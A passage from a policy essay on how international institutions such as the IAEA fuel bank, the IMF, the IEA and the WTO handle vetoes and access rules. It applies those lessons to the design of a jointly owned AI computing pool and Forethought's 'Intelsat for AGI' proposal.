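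The bank's final criteria also avoid part of the problem because they require exceptional circumstances that affected the availability or transfer of the uranium, and no longer depend on whether the cause was commercial. Whether other sellers could supply the uranium still matters, but a state can support its case with the refusals it has received.

A low standard of proof makes sense for this bank. If the Director General wrongly rejects a claim, a power plant may have to shut down, whereas wrongly accepting one lets a state under full inspection buy some reactor fuel at replacement cost. Wrongly releasing a powerful AI model could do far more harm, so a pool might reasonably demand stronger evidence.

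Goldschmidt also thought the draft was too lenient because it excluded a state only if the Board was considering a "specific report" on its safeguards. He warned that serious problems could exist without one. The final criterion covers any safeguards "issues" before the Board. The broader wording catches more real problems, but it gives a hostile state more ways to create an obstacle.

### Criteria that exclude, and criteria that change

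Members can write criteria that shut out particular states without naming them. The 2009 draft required only a safeguards agreement covering the uranium supplied. Goldschmidt noted that this would have opened the bank to the recognised nuclear-weapon states and to countries outside the NPT. The final version requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement. India cannot buy from the bank because it has placed only some of its reactors under inspection, but it voted for the bank and said it wanted to take part as a supplier. A separate British-led guarantee for enrichment services goes further and, according to the IAEA, requires the recipient to belong to the NPT.

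These exclusions serve the bank's stated purpose of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but a majority could use the same technique to exclude a member it simply disliked.

The Board can also change the criteria later. It needs a two-thirds majority to reconsider a proposal within four months of adopting it. After that, an ordinary majority can change the decision at any meeting that has the item on its agenda. If all 35 governors voted, 18 could add a condition, and if only 28 voted, as in 2010, 15 could. The bank's criteria therefore protect a state much better from one hostile government than from a hostile majority.

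The Board could strengthen that protection by deciding, again by ordinary majority, that changes to the criteria require a two-thirds majority. Twelve of the 35 governors could then block any change, including one that fixes a bad criterion, so a pool might prefer a notice period. If new criteria took effect only after a year and applied to every member, a majority could not use them to win a dispute already under way.

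### Automatic drawing at the IMF

The founders of the IMF also argued over whether members should be able to draw money by right or only at the fund's discretion. Keynes expected Britain to be a borrower and wanted drawing to be automatic. His 1943 plan for an International Clearing Union gave each country an overdraft limit based on its prewar trade. A country could increase its debt by up to a quarter of that limit each year without asking permission. Harry Dexter White of the US Treasury was behind the rival plan. The United States would provide most of the money, and its negotiators wanted the fund to be able to question a request.

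The original Articles of 1944 seemed to give Keynes much of what he wanted. A member was "entitled" to buy another member's currency if it met several conditions, which left very different amounts of discretion:

- Its purchases stayed within fixed limits, normally a quarter of its quota in 12 months. This was a matter of arithmetic.
- It "represented" that it needed the currency now, for payments consistent with the Articles.
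- The IMF had not declared it ineligible, which took a decision by the fund.

The dispute then turned to the meaning of "represents". If a member only had to state its need, it could draw almost automatically. In 1948 the executive directors decided that the word meant "declares", but that the IMF could challenge a declaration for good reasons. This interpretation gave White's side much of what the text had left unsettled. Members of an AI pool could lose an automatic right in the same way if the pool's board had the final say on what the criteria meant.

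Drawing is still automatic for the reserve tranche, the quarter of its quota that a member normally pays in widely accepted currencies or SDRs. To draw on it, the member must declare a need for foreign currency, but under the present Article V such requests "shall not be subject to challenge". The other members give up little, because the member takes out roughly what it put in. A computing pool could similarly guarantee each member a minimum amount of computing time in proportion to its contribution, and use stricter criteria for anything above that.

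Even when a state's right cannot be challenged, only a recognised government can exercise it. In August 2021, after the Taliban took Kabul, the IMF announced that Afghanistan could not use the fund's resources because governments had not agreed on whom to recognise there.

The Flexible Credit Line, which the IMF created in 2009, applies criteria fixed in advance to much larger sums. It is for countries with very strong economies and policies. IMF staff assess an applicant against nine published criteria, including low and stable inflation, sustainable public debt and a sound banking system. Staff can measure inflation, but they have to judge whether debt is sustainable and the banking system is sound. A country that meets the criteria still needs the Executive Board to approve the credit line by a majority of the votes cast.

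The credit line protects a country mainly by letting it get through the political decision in a calm year and take the money in a crisis. Once the Board has approved the line, the country can draw the whole amount whenever it chooses, without agreeing to new policies. The protection lasts only one or two years, and a two-year line needs a review halfway through. Colombia got a two-year line in April 2024. A year later the IMF had not completed the review, and Colombia could not draw until it did, although nobody had voted to end its access.

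### Three criteria for computing time

Suppose the nine-member pool decides to release computing time each quarter to every member that meets three criteria. The member with three votes applies, and member A wants to stop it from getting the time.

| Criterion | What settles it | Can A contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| The member's payment for the quarter has reached the pool's account | A bank record | No |
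| After an audit in the past year, the pool's director has certified that the member meets the published security standard | The director's finding | Yes, but the director decides |
| The pool's board is not considering any concern about the member's use of its computing time | The board's business at the time | Yes, by raising a concern |

The last criterion, modelled on the IAEA's, is the weak point. A can stop a release by submitting a complaint the day before, without an ally or any evidence, and the 3-vote member could do the same to A. This wording gives all nine members something close to a veto, which is worse than an ordinary vote at a threshold of 51.

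The pool could instead require that the member have no finding of misuse in force against it, and let the board adopt such a finding only with 60 of the 100 votes. To exclude the 3-vote member, A would then need 20 votes from other members, which means at least two allies. With a threshold of 51, the 12-vote member's support would be enough. With a threshold above 60, the board could never make a finding against A without A's votes.

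This wording works badly when a complaint is true and urgent. The pool could let the director suspend a member for, say, 14 days while the board considers the evidence. The suspension should end after that unless the board has made a finding. Nobody should be able to renew it on the same evidence, because a state could otherwise regain its veto by repeating its complaint.

The audit criterion leaves A some influence. The pool can't remove that influence, but could limit it by choosing auditors by lot from a list agreed in advance, publishing the tests and giving the director 30 days to decide. *Supply that continues unless a majority stops it* covers what should happen if the director misses the deadline.

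How the director is appointed matters just as much. If appointment takes 67 votes, as it would under a rule copied from the IAEA's two-thirds majority, A can block every candidate and leave nobody to certify anyone. The pool should therefore require no more than 60 votes to appoint a director and keep the old one in office until a successor is ready.

A purely factual criterion can also give one state a veto. Suppose the pool also requires members to hold every export licence the supplier's government demands. Anyone can check whether a member has the licences, so the director needs no judgement. But that government can refuse to issue one, and the pool's rules would then require the director to withhold the member's computing time. A pool that wants to prevent a cut-off should not require any document that only one member can issue.

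## Supply that continues unless a majority stops it

Release criteria can give a member computing time without a political vote, but the pool also needs a rule for taking that time away. Under a reverse decision rule, a measure takes effect unless a stated majority votes to stop it. If the pool applies this rule to supply, access continues by default.

### Who has to find the votes

In the nine-member pool, member A can cut off the 3-vote member by voting no if each release of computing time needs 67 votes. If computing time instead continues unless 67 votes are cast to stop it, A needs 27 more votes from at least three allies. A also gains nothing by postponing the vote, since supply continues in the meantime.

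The main drawback of the reverse rule is that it also protects a member that deserves to lose its supply. A no longer has a veto over release, but it gains one over cut-offs because the other eight members cannot reach 67 votes without it. A can therefore block a cut-off aimed at itself, or at an ally that leaks a model or uses it to attack other members' networks.

A lower threshold weakens that protection but makes it easier for A to cut off another member's supply. The table shows both effects when other members want to end the 3-vote member's supply and that member votes no wherever it has a vote.

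| Needed to stop supply | Allies A needs to cut the member off | Can the others cut it off if A objects? |
|---|---|---|
| 67 of all 100 votes | 3 | no |
| 60 of all 100 votes | 2 | no, they have 57 |
| 49 of the 97 votes the accused does not hold | 1 | yes, they have 57 |
| 6 of the 8 other members, one vote each | 5 | yes, unless two more members object |

Counting members instead of votes does best on both tests, but it would also let the six smallest members, with 38 votes, cut off A, the largest contributor.

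The threshold for stopping supply should be a share of all votes, not of votes cast. If it were two-thirds of votes cast and members holding 40 of the 100 votes stayed away, A would have 40 of the remaining 60 and could cut off another member alone.

### The oil-sharing trigger

In 1973 Arab oil producers cut production and embargoed several countries, including the United States and the Netherlands. The industrial countries could not agree on a joint response because their organisation, the OECD, needed unanimity to act. In 1974 a group of them created the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose founding treaty commits members to share oil in an emergency.

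Three kinds of shortfall trigger sharing:

- Under Article 13, the group loses at least 7% of its normal consumption. Every member must then cut its own consumption by 7%, and those with more oil than their calculated share must supply those with less.
- Under Article 14, the group loses at least 12%, and the required cut rises to 10%.
- Under Article 17, a single member loses more than 7%. It absorbs the first 7% itself and the others make up the rest, so a country that lost 12% would receive 5%.

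The agency's staff, the Secretariat, decide whether a shortfall has occurred. A committee of member governments and then the Governing Board review the finding within days. Under Article 19, sharing goes ahead unless the Board votes within 48 hours to stop it, limit it or change the timetable. The whole process takes at most 24 days, according to the history the IEA published in 1994.

The majority needed to stop sharing oil depends on who is short of it. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as amended in February 2022 and published on Likumi.lv, lists 30 countries. Each has three general votes, and they divide another 100 votes according to oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, followed by Japan with 17.

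| Decision to stop sharing | Votes required | What that means | Enough to keep sharing going |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group as a whole is short | 68 of 90 general votes and 60% of combined votes | 23 countries with 114 combined votes | any 8 countries, or 77 combined votes |
| One member is short | 81 of 90 general votes | 27 countries | any 4 countries |

No country alone can stop the sharing or keep it going. The United States would need at least three allies to defeat a motion to stop sharing across the group. When a single member is short of oil, consumption votes do not count, so that member needs only three others to keep its supply. This protection is stronger than the one for group-wide sharing, and it covers an embargo aimed at one country, which is the case closest to a political cut-off. If the Board votes to stop, an ordinary majority can reverse that decision at any time.

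The reverse rule applies only after the Secretariat makes a finding. A member can ask for one, and if the Secretariat has not made it within 72 hours, the member can take its case to the Board. Article 21 then requires a majority in favour of sharing, so the default becomes no supply.

In May 1979, during the disruption that followed the Iranian revolution, Sweden's oil shortfall exceeded 7%, and it asked the International Energy Agency (IEA) for help under Article 17. The IEA's Board found too little support and sent the matter back to the Secretariat, which blamed a severe winter, Swedish price controls and technical problems, among other causes. Several oil companies said they would consider helping, and the shortage eased. A year later the IEA's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to members that sharing was meant for cases such as embargoes, wars and natural disasters, not for strikes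 or normal market movements. Staff now had to judge the cause of a shortfall as well as its size, although the treaty's percentages had looked like a purely factual test.

The IEA describes Sweden's request as the only one up to 1994. The US Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) confirms that nobody had triggered the sharing system by then. In 1995 members agreed to consider releasing emergency stocks before sharing oil. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions from 1991 to March 2026 and does not mention the sharing system, so the system has probably never operated.

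The most recent of these actions followed the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz in the conflict that began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil. According to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), they had released about 330 million by mid-October. The members took only 11 days to reach unanimity, less than half the maximum time allowed under the sharing procedure. But every importer suffered from the same shortage and wanted lower prices, whereas a vote on rescuing one embargoed member could divide them.

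Nobody knows whether governments would obey the trigger. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990), an editorial from the Gulf crisis, predicted that Japan and Germany would probably balk at sharing oil. The treaty has no formal penalties for refusing, and the IEA relies mainly on members' fear that the system would collapse. A computing pool would face the same problem if each member kept control of its own chips.

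### Rulings at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) makes it even harder to stop a decision. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts hears the case. Before 1995, the losing country could block the panel's report by objecting. Under Article 16 of the WTO's dispute rules, members now adopt a report unless they all agree to reject it or a party appeals. Rejection would require the winner's agreement, and members have never rejected a report this way. The same requirement for unanimous rejection, known as reverse consensus, applies to setting up a panel and authorising trade retaliation.

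The United States disabled the system without changing any of these rules. Appeals go to an Appellate Body of seven members, three of whom hear each case. WTO members appoint them by ordinary consensus, with no fallback vote, so one objection can leave a seat empty. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and then blocked appointments to vacant seats, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers and missed its deadlines. By 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal.

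Under Article 16, members cannot adopt a panel report until any appeal is complete. A losing country can therefore delay the ruling indefinitely by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this a week later in a steel dispute with India, and Indonesia did it in 2022 after losing to the European Union over nickel exports. The European Union, China and other members have set up appeal by arbitration as an alternative, but it binds only those that join.

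An AI pool with a reverse rule could fail the same way if supply depended on an auditor or appeals panel that A could leave unstaffed. Auditors and panel members, like the pool's director, should stay in office until their successors are ready. An earlier ruling should stand if an appeal misses its deadline.

The pool would need a similar rule for a director who misses the 30-day deadline for certifying a data centre's security. An existing member's last certificate could remain valid until the director decides, so that A would gain nothing by encouraging delay. Missing the deadline should not count as approving a new applicant, because nobody has yet checked its security. The applicant could instead take its case to the board and win with 51 votes, much as an oil importer can go to the IEA's Board.

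### The Iran snapback

A reverse decision rule can also make supply easier to stop. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Western governments wanted the power to restore United Nations sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so.

Security Council Resolution 2231 avoided that veto by having the Council vote on continuing sanctions relief instead of ending it. Any state participating in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. If the Council did not adopt a resolution to continue the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions alone by making the complaint and vetoing the resolution.

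France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. France or the United Kingdom could have vetoed the resolution even if the other members had supported it. Germany could also have started the process alone, but it had no Council seat that year and would have needed other states to defeat the resolution.

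The right to complain mattered as much as the vote. The United States tried to use the same procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that Resolution 2231 still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and its president took no action. In 2025 Russia and China disputed the three European states' right to give notice and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A default can therefore determine the formal outcome while members disagree about whether anyone validly triggered it.

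If the nine-member pool copied this procedure with a threshold of 67, A could accuse the 3-vote member of misuse, wait 30 days and then defeat the vote to continue supply. The pool should therefore vote on whether to stop supply, never on whether to continue it.

### Renewal dates

An expiry date gives members the same power without anyone having to make a complaint. If access lasts two years and renewal takes 67 votes, A can cut off every other member at the end of each term by withholding its consent. Months before then, it could threaten to do so to win concessions on something else. If renewal took 51 votes, A would need allies to block it, so the expiry date would give it much less power.

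The European Union recently removed such a hidden veto. It had frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and all 27 members had to agree to renew the freeze every six months. Unanimity is the default in EU foreign policy (Verfassungsblog, *Towards Qualified Majority Voting in EU Foreign Policy*, 2026). One government could have ended the freeze by refusing to renew it, even if the other 26 wanted to keep it.

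On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU used a different legal power, Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and needs only a qualified majority. The new regulation prohibits transferring the assets back to Russia and does not need renewing every six months. Hungary and Slovakia voted against it, but they have only about 3% of the EU's population. They can no longer release the money by refusing to renew the freeze.

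This protected the freeze from one or two governments, but a majority could use the same method to remove a safeguard. Hungary argued that the change unlawfully bypassed its veto. If an AI pool's founding text included two procedures for the same decision, members would be tempted to choose whichever suited them. The text should specify one procedure for ending access and state that it overrides the others.

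Renewal dates are still useful because they force members to review old arrangements. The oil-sharing treaty keeps that benefit without giving any one member a veto. Under Article 69, the treaty had an initial term of ten years and now continues until the Governing Board votes by majority to end it. An AI pool could likewise review each member's access every two years and let supply continue unless the board votes to stop it. Proposals for AI chips that stop working when their permission expires take the opposite approach (*Rules proposed for shared AI compute and weights*).

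### Suspending a member for cause

A pool must still be able to suspend a member that misuses what it receives. International bodies differ in who can start a suspension and how many votes it takes.

| Measure | Who can start it | Majority | Does the accused vote? | Until the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU membership rights, including votes (Article 7) | a third of the member states, or the European Commission | unanimity of the other members to find a serious breach, then a qualified majority to suspend | no | rights continue |
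| EU budget payments (2020 regulation) | the Commission | qualified majority | yes | payments normally continue |
| UN membership rights (Article 5) | the Security Council | a recommendation that no permanent member vetoes, then two-thirds of the General Assembly | yes | rights continue |
| Seat on the UN Human Rights Council | any UN member | two-thirds of General Assembly members voting yes or no | yes | the state keeps its seat |
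| IAEA assistance (Article XII) | inspectors, through the Director General | majority of governors voting | yes, if it has a seat on the Board | the state gets a reasonable time to comply |

The EU has used two of these procedures against Hungary, with different results. The European Parliament triggered the preliminary step of the Article 7 process in 2018, but seven years later the Council had still not voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach. Sanctions under Article 7 require a unanimous finding by the other members. The Commission had begun the same process against Poland in 2017, and for years each government could count on the other to block that finding. In December 2022, the Council used the budget regulation to suspend about €6.3 billion in funding for Hungary, which could not block the decision alone because it required only a qualified majority.

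The United Nations shows a similar difference. It has never suspended a state's membership rights under Article 5 of its Charter, where any permanent member of the Security Council can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. But in April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. If abstentions had counted as votes against, the proposal would have had only 53% support, short of the required two-thirds.

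The accusing state can normally vote too, while the Commission and the IAEA's inspectors cannot. A rule excluding the accuser would be easy to evade, because A could ask an ally with five votes to bring the complaint and keep its own 40 for the decision. The accused cannot avoid exclusion this way, so excluding it is still worthwhile. A pool can better protect members from malicious accusations by requiring evidence from an independent investigator and the support of several members before a vote.

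The investigator should not be able to impose a lasting suspension that stands unless members overturn it. The EU has a similar rule for euro countries that break its deficit rules. Since 2011, a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the Council rejects it within ten days. Seikel (2016) argues that this shifted power from governments to the Commission. In July 2016 the Commission chose to recommend cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal, so its judgement mattered more than the automatic procedure. In the nine-member pool, if overturning the director's suspension took 67 votes, the director and A could together keep any member cut off indefinitely.

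Smaller breaches may not need a vote. When the IEA calculates how much oil a member should receive, it assumes that the member has kept the required reserves and cut its consumption as promised, so a member that has done neither gets no extra oil to make up for it. A pool could treat late payments this way, reducing a member's computing time by the share of its contribution that it has not paid. The penalty would be predictable, and neither A nor a majority could turn a small debt into a complete cut-off.

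## Stopping supply without a vote

The nine-member pool continues every member's computing time unless members cast 60 votes to stop it. Member A wants to cut off the 3-vote member, but it has only 40 votes and finds no allies. But the pool's data centre is on A's territory, and A's government orders the company that runs it to close the 3-vote member's account. That member loses its computing time, even though the pool's decision is still valid.

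A state has an effective veto over someone's supply if every working route to the recipient depends on something the state controls, such as a site, a licence, a railway line or a key. If even one working route doesn't depend on the state, the state can make supply slower or more expensive but can't stop it.

### Six sources of an effective veto

| Source | How a state could use it | Could a voting rule remove it? |
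|---|---|---|
| Law of the supplier's home state | Refuse an export licence or order a company to close accounts | No, the company has to obey its government whatever the pool decides |
| Territory | Close the site, cut its electricity or seize the machines | No, but members can vote to build elsewhere |
| Transit | Refuse passage to a train, a ship or a data cable | No, but members can vote to pay for a second route |
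| Keys and software updates | Withhold a key, or send an update that disables or weakens the system | Yes, if the pool holds the keys and can maintain the software itself |
| Money | Stop paying | Partly: an old budget can stay in force, but a vote can't make a state pay |
| Withdrawal | Leave and take its contribution along | No, but the founding treaty can require notice |

Export law often has the widest reach because it can apply to a company's chips and models in other countries, as the American order of June 2026 did. Moving the data centre out of A's territory therefore removes only part of A's power if one of A's companies still runs it.

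Keys and updates let a state weaken supply without ending it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) compares hosted models with fighter aircraft, which change little after delivery. The provider of a hosted model, however, can keep limiting or reconfiguring it. A member might keep its account but find that the model has become worse at the tasks the member needs. A rule against complete cut-offs alone would not cover this, so a pool's agreement should specify which version each member gets.

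The fuel bank's founders collected pledges of about $150 million at the start, enough to cover the estimated costs until 2036, so no donor can close the bank by skipping a yearly payment. The IMF's stalled quota increase shows the danger of waiting for a national legislature to act. Paying in advance suits a warehouse with low running costs, but an AI pool also has to keep buying new chips.

A notice period gives the other members time to replace a departing state's chips. But a state that ignores its other obligations may also ignore the notice period.

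### COVAX and India's export restrictions

The vaccine alliance Gavi, the World Health Organization and other bodies set up COVAX in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for many countries at once and share them by an agreed formula. Participants were to receive doses roughly in proportion to their populations until each had enough for 20% of its people. The first round of allocations, as published by Gavi, covered 142 participants.

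Nearly three-quarters of the initial supply came from one Indian supplier, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. That supplier, the Serum Institute of India, had a contract to supply 64 lower-income economies, including India. The contract also included money to expand the institute's production, as Gavi (2021) explained when deliveries began to slip.

In March 2021 a severe second wave of infections hit India, and the government held back export licences, according to Inquirer's *COVAX vaccines for poor countries delayed by India* (2021). COVAX had received 28 million doses from the institute by 25 March. It had expected another 40 million that month and up to 50 million in April. Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, told its board on 22 March that export restrictions would keep the institute from delivering 90 million contracted doses in the coming months,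 according to the meeting's minutes.

Gavi and its partners wrote in a joint statement that by late May COVAX had delivered just over 70 million doses from all makers and expected to be 190 million short by the end of June. The target for the end of 2021 was two billion. *Shared health governance, mutual collective accountability, and transparency in COVAX* quotes a participant who put the actual total at 950 million, which is consistent with *COVID-19 Vaccines*, which dates the billionth dose to 15 January 2022.

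India's restrictions explain much of the spring shortfall but only part of the full year's. Patents also limited who could make the vaccines, and richer countries had bought much of the early production for themselves.

India took part in COVAX but didn't need a vote to stop vaccine shipments, because the supply contract bound only the manufacturer and the government controlled the export licences. COVAX's sharing formula could only divide the doses that arrived. A promise from the government to allow exports might have helped, though few governments would export a scarce vaccine while their own hospitals were overflowing.

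India was not trying to punish the recipients, either. *Addressing Different Needs* describes the halt as a temporary response to a shortage at home. A state that hosts shared computing power might likewise reserve the machines for its own defence during a wave of cyberattacks.

### The fuel bank's host and its neighbours

The IAEA tried to protect its uranium from Kazakhstan, the state that stores it. *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2016), the law that approved the host-state agreement, bars Kazakhstan from searching, confiscating or otherwise interfering with the uranium by government order, court ruling or new legislation. Kazakhstan also promises not to obstruct the uranium's movement and exempts it from export bans. The IAEA can put its own locks and seals on the uranium and pays one euro a year for storage, so Kazakhstan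 can't use the rent as leverage.

A host could still delay a shipment. Kazakh safety law applies to the warehouse, and the plant that runs it needs a Kazakh licence, although the agreement obliges Kazakhstan to ensure that a licensed operator is always available. The IAEA must also list anything it wants to export at least 90 days in advance, which gives a third state time to put pressure on the Kazakh government.

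If the two sides can't settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it. One side can take six months to name its arbitrator, and the first two arbitrators can take another six to agree on a chairman, before the president of the International Court of Justice makes the missing appointment. A host could therefore delay the hearing by about a year, and a reactor may need new fuel sooner than that.

Kazakhstan would have to pay to move the uranium bank abroad if its breach ended the agreement. But the IAEA would first have to give a year's notice, and would then need Kazakhstan to let the uranium leave, which a hostile host would already be refusing to do.

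The agreement runs for ten years from January 2017 and renews for another ten unless one side gives a year's notice. Either side could have given notice by January 2026 to end it in 2027. If neither did, neither can leave before 2037 unless the other breaches the agreement.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so shipments also depend on its neighbours. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*, the IAEA's Board approved a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, together with the host agreement. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes how the first 32 cylinders travelled by ship from France to Russia and then by train to Kazakhstan in 2019. The other 28 contained Kazakh uranium that a Russian plant had enriched, so the IAEA depended on Russia for all 60 cylinders.

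The bank has another route out through China, which agreed in April 2017 to let the uranium cross its territory, according to NEI Magazine. In World Nuclear News' *China may act as transit route for new fuel bank*, a Kazakh official mentioned a third possible route, across the Caspian Sea, but added that the region was not very stable. Since 2018, Kazakhstan's uranium company, Kazatomprom, has worked on a western route that avoids Russia. Energy Intelligence's *Kazatomprom's Batyrbayev on the Trans-Caspian Route and Alashankou* reports that the pressure to find such a route grew after the invasion of Ukraine.

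To see how much a second route helps, suppose that Kazakhstan, Russia and China would each refuse a given shipment with a probability of 10%, independently of one another. If the only route runs through Russia, both Kazakhstan and Russia have to agree, so the shipment gets out with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Adding a route through China raises the probability to 0.9 × 0.99, or 89%, because Kazakhstan and at least one of the other two then have to agree. Almost all the remaining risk comes from Kazakhstan, which is on every route. Russia and China might well refuse together, in which case the second route would add less.

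Russia has much more control over its own reserve at Angarsk. As Khlopkov explains in Yudin's volume, the uranium belongs to Russia until it reaches the port of St Petersburg. The IAEA insisted on this late transfer to limit its liability for an accident on the way. Russia has promised to issue the necessary licences in good time, and the Director General doesn't need its consent to order a delivery. But Russia could still block a delivery by breaking its promise and keeping the uranium in Siberia.

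### Export permission in advance

The British-led Nuclear Fuel Assurance is meant to settle export licensing before a dispute begins. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) contains a model agreement between a supplier state, a recipient state and the IAEA. The supplier state attaches the export licence to the agreement and promises to issue it promptly once the Director General confirms that the recipient qualifies. The supplier state may not revoke or suspend the licence unless its international obligations or its published export licensing standards require it to.

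These exceptions are wide. The published standards include the supplier's own legislation, and the text does not limit them to those in force at signing. A government could therefore pass a new restriction and cut off supply without breaking the agreement, although it would have to do so publicly. The guarantee applies only "so far as it is able" and lasts at most three years. Disputes go to negotiation unless the parties agree on another procedure.

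Another clause could make a cut-off easier. The supplier must suspend the licence whenever the Director General can't confirm that the recipient still qualifies. As at the fuel bank, a recipient qualifies only if the IAEA's Board is not considering any safeguards issue concerning it. A hostile state could therefore interrupt current deliveries, as well as delay new ones, by raising such an issue.

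Britain originally proposed legally binding assurances with the IAEA as guarantor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that gave the fuel bank $50 million. In the weaker 2011 model, the IAEA confirms that the recipient qualifies but does not act as guarantor.

An AI pool could ask A for a licence that lasts as long as A's commitment of chips, under standards fixed on the day of signature. A's legislature would have to write these terms into national law, because officials might otherwise have to enforce an export statute that contradicts them. The legislature could still repeal the law, but a ministry could no longer lawfully end supply overnight with a letter. Chicago Policy Review proposes something similar for America's allies. They would be protected against abrupt withdrawal, and in return would accept common cybersecurity standards and limits on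 passing the technology on.

Companies can also promise to resist orders to stop supply. Microsoft told European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services there, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. A lawsuit may eventually overturn an unlawful order, but the company normally has to obey in the meantime.

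### Remedies against a state that breaks its word

| Remedy | Does it restrain a state that is willing to break its word? |
|---|---|
| Advance export consent | No, though the state has to break the agreement openly or change its law |
| Host-state agreement and immunities | No, except through the cost of the breach |
| Sites in several countries | Yes, for machines outside the reach of the state's companies and export law |
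| Stocks that recipients hold | Yes, until they run out or become outdated |
| Penalties | Only if other members already hold something the state wants back |

If each member of the nine-member pool hosts the chips it contributes, A has 40% of them and the others together have 60%. When A closes its site, the others can still serve the 3-vote member. If they stop serving A, they can give every remaining member its full share. However, they can't train a model that needs more than 60% of the pool's chips at once, so A keeps an effective veto over the largest training runs but not over everyday use.

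Spreading a system across countries can also create new vetoes. If each site holds a different part of a model and the model needs all of them, any host can stop its use. No single host can do this if every site has a complete copy.

A host also has to be able to resist stronger states. In 2026 the IAEA's head spoke of Kazakhstan as a possible custodian for Iran's enriched uranium. *The Kazakh route for negotiations on Iranian uranium* (Rozanskij, 2026) argues that the main obstacle is trust, because only Russia and China could guarantee that Iran would get the uranium back if the deal failed. A small host may have less reason of its own to cut others off, but it will find it harder to refuse when a great power asks it to.

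How long a stock protects a member depends on the good. The fuel bank's 90 tonnes are enough for one full reactor core or three partial reloads, and a power plant can keep its own spare fuel. Vaccines expire, and computing time can't be stored at all because unused hours are lost. A copy of model weights remains useful until newer versions make it outdated.

Copies of the weights also make misuse harder to stop. The British model agreement lets the supplier demand its uranium back if the recipient breaks the terms, but a member that returned model weights could secretly keep a copy. A pool would therefore have to vet members before it hands over weights.

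A fine adds little if A can choose not to pay it, so a deposit is more credible. If half of A's chips were in other members' countries and belonged to the pool, A would lose the use of them on the day it closed its own site. The European Union's freeze of Russian central bank assets shows that states can withhold what an offender has left on their territory. But the freeze did not end the war in Ukraine, so a deposit deters only a state that values the deposit more than what it hopes to gain.

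### Are voting rules only decoration?

A sceptic could argue that these effective vetoes make the voting rules irrelevant:

1. A member receives supply only if whoever physically controls it lets it through.
2. A vote does not change who has that control.
3. A state in control will stop supply whenever it expects to gain more than it loses.
4. Nobody can force a powerful state to restart supply in time.

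If all four claims are true, the state in control decides who gets supply, and the votes only record what that state allows. India's restrictions and the American order of June 2026 both seem to support this.

Supply depends on the cooperation of whoever controls it, and Kazakhstan's arbitration clause suggests that legal remedies would often come too late. But a vote on where to build or what to buy can change who has control, unlike a vote on this quarter's computing time. The IAEA's Board voted in 2010 to create the fuel bank, and the agency now owns uranium in a country that is not one of the main sellers of enriched uranium.

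Rules can also help if the sceptic is right that a state weighs its gains and losses, because anything that raises its losses will prevent some cut-offs. Under an agreement, A would be breaking a commitment rather than merely declining to share. That would give the other members grounds to withhold their own contributions and might give companies grounds to sue. A formal veto would remove these consequences, because A could then cut others off lawfully and without giving a reason.

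The IMF offers some evidence that a powerful state will accept losing a vote. The fund is based in Washington and often lends in dollars, so the American government could probably obstruct a payment. Yet the Board approved four loans over American opposition in one quarter of 2025, and nothing suggests that the United States then tried to block the payments. But those loans mattered little to American security, so they don't show what the United States would do about an AI model it considered dangerous.

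COVAX supports the sceptic less than it first appears to, because the stakes were very high and the agreement did not bind the Indian government's licensing decisions. It shows that a sharing formula alone is not enough, but not that a government would ignore a firm commitment when less was at stake.

Rules matter most for assets that the dominant state can't reach. If the pool kept complete copies of its model in two other countries, on chips that A's companies neither own nor maintain, A could withhold only the next version. The members' votes would decide who may use the current one, so the threshold would again determine whether A alone could cut off the 3-vote member. This would be hard to arrange while American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

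## Rules proposed for shared AI compute and weights

In January 2026 Forethought published the most detailed plan for a jointly owned AI project, a plain-English draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". The organisation would build AGI for its members and own the resulting models. The plan accepts American dominance from the start. It is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong.

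### Forethought's Intelsat for AGI

The project would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are essential to making advanced chips. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning roughly those that don't attack members or train the largest models without permission. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%.

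Votes are allocated by equity, but companies have no votes. Most decisions need more than half of the votes, while major decisions need two-thirds. Major decisions include releasing a model's weights, deploying a model, rejecting an applicant for membership and deciding whether a country is in good standing.

The others hold at most 48% of the equity, so they can't pass anything without the United States, which can pass ordinary decisions alone. Allotting computing time is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States would presumably control it.

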